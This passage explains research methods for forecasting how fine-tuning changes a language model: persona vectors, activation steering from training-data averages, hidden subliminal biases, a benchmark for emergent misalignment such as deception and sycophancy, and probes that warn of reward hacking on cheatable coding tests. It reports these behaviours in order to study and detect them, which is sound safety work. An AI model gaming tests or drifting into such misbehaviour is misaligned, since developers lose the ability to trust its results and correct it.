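Jones and colleagues forecast the same quantity using one attempt per query. Their forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

The forecast applies to a fixed model, but training changes the model. The forecast could therefore show whether a run is likely to encounter an exploit at all, but not what happens once training starts to reinforce it. Deng and colleagues simulate that later stage, using an arbitrary starting probability for prompts where sampling found no exploits. Extrapolation could replace that value with a realistic range of small probabilities, but it wouldn't show which prompts have the highest ones.

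## Forecasting behaviour from the training data and the model's activations

SFT trains a model to imitate given answers, so sampling the starting model may reveal little about how the trained model will behave. But the developer has the training examples and can compare them with the model before training, either by reading them or by examining the model's activations as it processes them.

### Directions inside a model

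Those numbers are the model's activations, the internal states that Im and Li compared for "Yes" and "No" statements. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces one list of numbers for every token. Texts that share a property, such as flattery, often have activations that differ from those of other texts in a consistent way. Researchers describe that difference as a direction, a list of numbers of the same length. Projecting a text's activations onto the direction gives a single number for how far they lie along it. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from its activations, often using such a projection.

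In a toy model with two activations, the activations average (5, 2) when the prompt asks for flattery and (2, −2) when the prompt forbids it. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so scaling it to length 1 gives a flattery direction of (0.6, 0.8). An answer with activations (3, 1) has a projection onto this direction of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions for character traits in this way, which they called persona vectors. To forecast how a dataset will change the model, the developer has the starting model answer the training prompts, then subtracts the average projection of its answers from the average projection of the training answers. If the training answers average 4.0 on the flattery direction and the model's own answers average 2.6, the difference is 1.4, and training should make the model flatter more. If the model's own answers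 average 4.0, the same dataset should have little effect on flattery. Like the log-loss, this projection difference measures distance from a target given as example answers, but it covers only one trait and so ignores most differences in wording.

According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), persona vectors predicted the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produced. The vectors also seem to help cause behaviour, since adding a misaligned persona's vector to a model's activations induced misaligned behaviour and subtracting it suppressed that behaviour. The method should work on base models too. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona vectors from saved versions of a base model and found that they formed early in pretraining and could still steer the finished OLMo 3 7B.

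A related check uses the training gradient, the direction in which a training step would change the model. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) studied methods that stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait from its training data. These methods changed the part of the gradient that lies along the trait's direction. Across six traits and four models, measuring this change before training was a useful diagnostic that took little compute, with some exceptions.

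A fixed direction may become less accurate as the model changes. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an exact formula for one training step. Let s be an answer's score for a trait, and w its probability after the step divided by its probability before. Averaging over the earlier model's answers,

change in average s = covariance of w and s + average of (w × change in s).

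The covariance is the quantity in Shapira and colleagues' theorem, applied to a single step. The last term is zero if the score depends only on the text, because a flattering answer remains flattering whichever model wrote it. But training can change the activations a model computes for the same text, and the direction that represents flattery may rotate. The projection difference doesn't account for these changes. In their experiment with activations, Soubki and colleagues avoided the problem by training only the layers above the one they measured.

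### Adding the training data's average to the model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, proposed a method that doesn't require finding a direction for each trait. It has four steps:

1. Feed the training examples to the starting model and record the activations at the last token of each example, in every layer.
2. Average them over the examples.
3. While the model answers test questions, add this average, multiplied by a chosen strength, to its activations.
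4. Count how often the answers show the behaviour of interest.

The hardest test used datasets with hidden biases. A model told to love pandas can write lists of numbers that never mention pandas, and another model trained on those lists may still come to prefer pandas, which researchers call subliminal learning. Wang and colleagues used four such datasets and removed any examples that seemed related to the bias. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found the remaining biases. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B, a post-trained model, named each favourite.

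| Hidden bias | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast was close for pandas and the UK, but it was 76 points too low for Reagan and in the wrong direction for New York. Training on ordinary data also cut the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so most of that fall came from something other than the hidden bias. The method cannot represent such side effects of training.

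The size of a forecast also depends on the strength. For each case, the researchers looked for the largest strength that still left the model coherent. With four examples from the Reagan dataset, the forecast was 15.6% at strength 1 and 17.6% at strength 2, but zero at strength 3 because the model no longer wrote sensible text. The method is therefore better at predicting the direction of a change than its size.

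The method's forecasts were less convincing for safety. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of a set of attack prompts before training, and training on four apparently harmless or code-related datasets raised this to between 41.85% and 47.85%. The method correctly forecast an increase for all four datasets but ranked them poorly. Its highest forecast was 52.1%, for a dataset that produced 44.85%, and it forecast only 45.05% for the dataset that produced the highest rate, 47.85%.

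For one dataset, subtracting the average raised the unsafe rate slightly more than adding it did (48.0% and 47.25%, both at strength 2). If the average represented what the model would learn, adding and subtracting it should have had opposite effects. Some of the forecast increase may have come merely from disturbing the model, although adding random numbers lowered the unsafe rate to 35.7%.

The forecasts took 10 to 27% of the GPU time needed for fine-tuning. On Gemma 3 12B, for example, the panda forecast took about 12 minutes and the training about two hours. The time saved is useful to a developer with many datasets to screen, but for a single small dataset, training a trial copy may be worth the extra time.

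### What preference pairs will teach

Preference pairs make forecasting easier because each pair shows which of two answers training will favour. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that appeared more often in the preferred answers of Dolci, the open dataset used for OLMo 3. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature may respond to religious texts, for example, or to the wording of a refusal.

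The researchers grouped related features, then grouped the preference pairs by subject, without using the labels. For each subject, they measured how much more often a group of features appeared in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, and compared that gap with the gap in the rest of the dataset. If the subject's gap was larger, they predicted that DPO would make those features more common.

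The researchers tested the method on a Llama 3.1 8B base model that had first been through SFT. They trained it with DPO, sampled answers before and after, and compared the actual changes with the predictions, which gave an R² of 0.9. A second version of the method, which predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt, reached 0.58. Many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably. Both tests used prompts from Dolci, so they don't show how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

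The method predicted some changes that a developer would want to know about. Dolci contained pairs that favoured complying with unsafe requests, and after DPO the model did refuse fewer harmful requests. Dolci also contained a small group of physics questions whose preferred answers went along with the user's speculative theories, and the trained model went along with such theories more often. An average over the whole dataset could easily miss a group that small. On general sycophancy tests, however, the model already scored high after SFT, and DPO changed little, so most of the problem had arisen before the stage the method examined.

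### A benchmark for forecasts

Methods based on activations can't be used on proprietary models, because their developers don't release the activations. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead tried to predict emergent misalignment from the text of the training data. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrowly flawed examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations.

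Their benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, has more than 5,000 questions about whether SFT on a particular dataset will increase a particular kind of failure in a particular model. It covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. All the models had already been post-trained. Ten of the datasets each teach one failure in one field, such as business advice that praises flawed plans. Six contain correct answers to factual questions. The other 16 come from two real post-training datasets, and most of them have flawed examples mixed in.

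To measure a failure, the researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer and three acceptable ones. In a sycophancy question, a user proposes putting all their savings into high-risk investments, and only one answer praises the idea. Each model answered every question 20 times before training and 20 times after. The failure rate is the share of misaligned choices, and a failure has emerged if the rise in this rate meets two conditions:

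1. It is consistent across questions, so that a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each question with itself before and after training, gives p < 0.05.
2. The average rise is greater than m + K × d, where m and d are the mean and standard deviation of the changes in the same model after training on the six factual datasets.

The researchers chose K for each model so that at most 5% of harmless training runs would meet the second condition by chance. If factual training raises a model's sycophancy rate by 0.2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K is 2, a rise has to exceed 0.8 points to meet the condition. Without this condition, a rise of 0.5 points could count as a failure, since 200 questions are enough to make it statistically significant.

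Their best forecaster combines four signals:

- **Base rate:** how often this failure emerged in other training runs, across models and datasets.
- **Coherence:** how consistently the dataset teaches this failure. One language model searches the dataset and writes a short report, and another uses the report to give a score.
- **Spillover:** the dataset's highest coherence score for any of the 16 failures.
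- **Starting rate:** the model's own failure rate on the 200 questions before training.

Measuring each signal in standard deviations from its average, the fitted formula is

log-odds of emergence = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate − 0.50 × coherence + 2.40 × spillover − 0.19 × starting rate.

If all four signals are average, the forecast is 12%. Raising coherence and spillover by one standard deviation each brings it to 48%, while raising only the starting rate by one standard deviation lowers it from 12% to 10%. The coherence and spillover scores are almost the same (their correlation is 0.97), so the formula can offset a negative weight on one with a larger positive weight on the other. The negative weight on coherence therefore doesn't mean that teaching a failure prevents it, and dropping coherence leaves the accuracy unchanged.

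The researchers fitted the formula on the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using datasets left out of the fitting. A failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases. The forecaster's AUROC was 0.801, meaning it had about an 80% chance of giving a higher forecast to a case where the failure emerged than to one where it didn't. Frontier language models that made forecasts after reading 100 of the training examples scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models asked to forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448.

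The prompted models seem to have lacked background knowledge more than reading ability. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.785 with the four signals, and the base rate alone scored 0.713, better than any model working from the examples. But the 426 cases come from only 27 training runs, and six of the nine test datasets are versions of a single dataset. Across 200 random splits of the models and datasets, the forecaster's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

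### Why the starting failure rate predicted so little

The starting rate is the signal closest to the gap between a model and its intended behaviour. It was also the weakest:

| Signal | AUROC alone | AUROC of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.713 | 0.655 |
| Coherence | 0.717 | 0.802 |
| Spillover | 0.688 | 0.809 |
| Starting rate | 0.410 | 0.782 |

(With all four signals, this version of the forecaster scored 0.797. The 0.801 above comes from refitting it with some additional data.)

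The starting rate alone had an AUROC of 0.410, slightly worse than guessing. For any one failure, the cases in which it emerged had started with slightly lower rates on average. A formula using the base rate and the starting rate ranked cases of the same failure with an AUROC of 0.700. The base rate is the same for all of those cases, so the ranking must have come entirely from the starting rate, with lower rates treated as riskier. This may partly reflect other differences between the five test models, but a developer who took a low starting rate as a sign of safety would still have been misled.

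The definition of emergence explains much of this, because it measures the rise in misbehaviour rather than the final level. A model that goes from 1% to 5% counts as a failure, while one that goes from 8% to 8.5% probably doesn't, even though the second model still misbehaves more often. Chen and colleagues attribute the reversed relationship largely to this scoring. The starting rate might well predict the final rate, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

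A starting rate affects when RL can first reinforce a behaviour, but SFT supplies the behaviour, so under SFT the dataset should matter more than the model's initial behaviour. The results fit this. Among the training cases, the choice of dataset accounted for up to 33% of the variation in whether a failure emerged, the choice of model for up to 19%, and the kind of failure for 8%. The remaining 40% came from noise and from differences in how particular datasets affected particular models.

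Even so, dropping the base rate hurt the forecasts more than dropping both dataset scores, which lowered the AUROC from 0.797 to 0.736. The base rate shows which failures are generally easy to induce, so it helps rank different failures but can't help a developer compare datasets on a single failure. For that comparison, the base rate alone had an AUROC of 0.500, which is chance, and the dataset scores raised the AUROC from 0.700 to 0.792.

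The design of the multiple-choice tests also made it unlikely that the starting rate would predict anything. The researchers discarded any question on which one of three frontier models chose the misaligned answer more than 20% of the time, and the target models' starting rates were around 3%. When nearly every model starts close to zero, small differences between them may not predict well how they would behave in a real conversation. A model can also recognise the sycophantic answer in a list and avoid it, yet write something similar when a user asks for advice. Base models' sycophancy rates were far higher in Yang and colleagues' tests, which leaves more room for differences between models.

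Chen and colleagues found direct evidence that the choice of test matters. When they used their signals to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, training added less misalignment, as measured by the multiple-choice tests. They then compared trained versions of GPT-4.1 in simulated conversations of up to 30 turns, with another model scoring the behaviour from 1 to 10. Training raised the score for concerning behaviour by 0.09 with the filtered data and 0.13 with the unfiltered data, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues also warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that measured rates of emergent misalignment depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. In their tests of eight models and 13 datasets, models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

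A starting rate may still help to predict how much a behaviour will change, though not in which direction. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked how likely models were to name particular animals while training on data with no intended bias. Higher starting probabilities fluctuated more (correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings) but didn't consistently rise or fall. The correlation is partly arithmetic, because a probability close to zero can't fall much further.

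### Small trials instead of measurements

A developer can also try out the training data in a prompt or on another model. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, taught three models one trait at a time, using SFT on 50 examples, and measured how 23 other traits changed. Some of the side effects were surprising. Training a model to be cooperative, for example, made all three more willing to comply with harmful requests. The researchers then compared several ways of forecasting these side effects:

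| Basis for the forecast | Rank correlation with the real side effects |
|---|---|
| The same SFT on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Eight examples in the prompt, base model | 0.67 |
| A system prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 |
| RL on the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's judgment | 0.35 |
| Eight examples in the prompt, post-trained model | 0.16 |

The two figures for examples in the prompt come from Qwen3.5-9B and its base version. This is only one pair of models, but the result is encouraging for anyone starting from a base model, since putting eight examples in a prompt takes far less compute than training. A base model continues whatever pattern is in its prompt, so the examples may change its behaviour in much the same way as training on them would. A post-trained model's behaviour is more fixed, and a few examples might not change it.

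The researchers also found that fine-tuning changed a model in characteristic ways, whatever trait they were teaching. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, drifted towards its base model. Some of the apparent effect of new training data may therefore be a partial loss of earlier post-training, which inspecting the data wouldn't reveal. If so, the gap between a post-trained model and its base version would help predict what further training might undo.

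Results from other models also improved forecasts on AlignmentForecastBench. Three frontier models scored between 0.57 and 0.64 when they had only the training examples, and between 0.72 and 0.76 when they also had results from weaker models trained on the same dataset. Most of the improvement came from the first weaker model. For a developer planning to train a large model, one trial run on a small model may be a better use of compute than a more elaborate analysis of the data.

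All these forecasts assume a particular training recipe. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping early prevented misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. For models that can be trained only through a company's interface, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment. A forecast based only on the data and the starting model would be the same for a short run and a long one, although only the long one may produce misalignment.

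### Probes for reward hacking

With RL, the model writes its own training answers, so there is no finished dataset to inspect, but activations can still be useful during the run. Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems whose tests it could cheat, and looked for three abilities that might come before hacking: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and explaining how to exploit the difference.

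They measured these abilities by questioning the model about a fixed set of solutions and projecting its activations onto a direction for each ability. They found each direction by subtracting the average activations for low-scoring responses from those for high-scoring ones. The table lists the training step at which each ability appeared.

| Ability | In activations | In answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
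| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting the tests | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining the exploit | 96 | 103 |

The hacking rate rose above 25% at about step 164 and stayed above it. The best early warning was the share of hacked solutions on which the model showed all three abilities when questioned. This share passed 35% around step 124, about 40 steps earlier. When a checkpoint hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high share, the model was hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later.

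Projecting the activations gave only four to seven steps' more warning than asking the model. The directions came from the checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had taken hold, so nobody could have used them to stop that run. To give early warning, directions from an earlier run with the same flaw would have to work on the new run. The directions' held-out AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 measure how well activations predict the scores for the model's answers to the questions, not how well they predict hacking.

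Removing all three directions from the activations cut the hack rate by 26 percentage points and hardly affected ordinary coding ability, which is good evidence that the directions are connected to hacking. They are therefore useful for studying how hacking develops, but that doesn't make them better than reading the answers for detecting it. If a faulty checker accepts a wrong number that appears in the prompt, a probe may detect the copying almost perfectly, but so will a program that compares the answer with the prompt. A probe is more useful when no program can check the answer, but the developer then has no reliable labels for training or testing it.

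Forecasting from activations is even harder before training, because a starting model that has never encountered the faulty tests may have no activations that correspond to exploiting them. A direction taken from a later checkpoint may also represent something different in the starting model. A low reading along that direction could therefore mean either that the model is unlikely to hack or that it hasn't yet learned what the direction detects.
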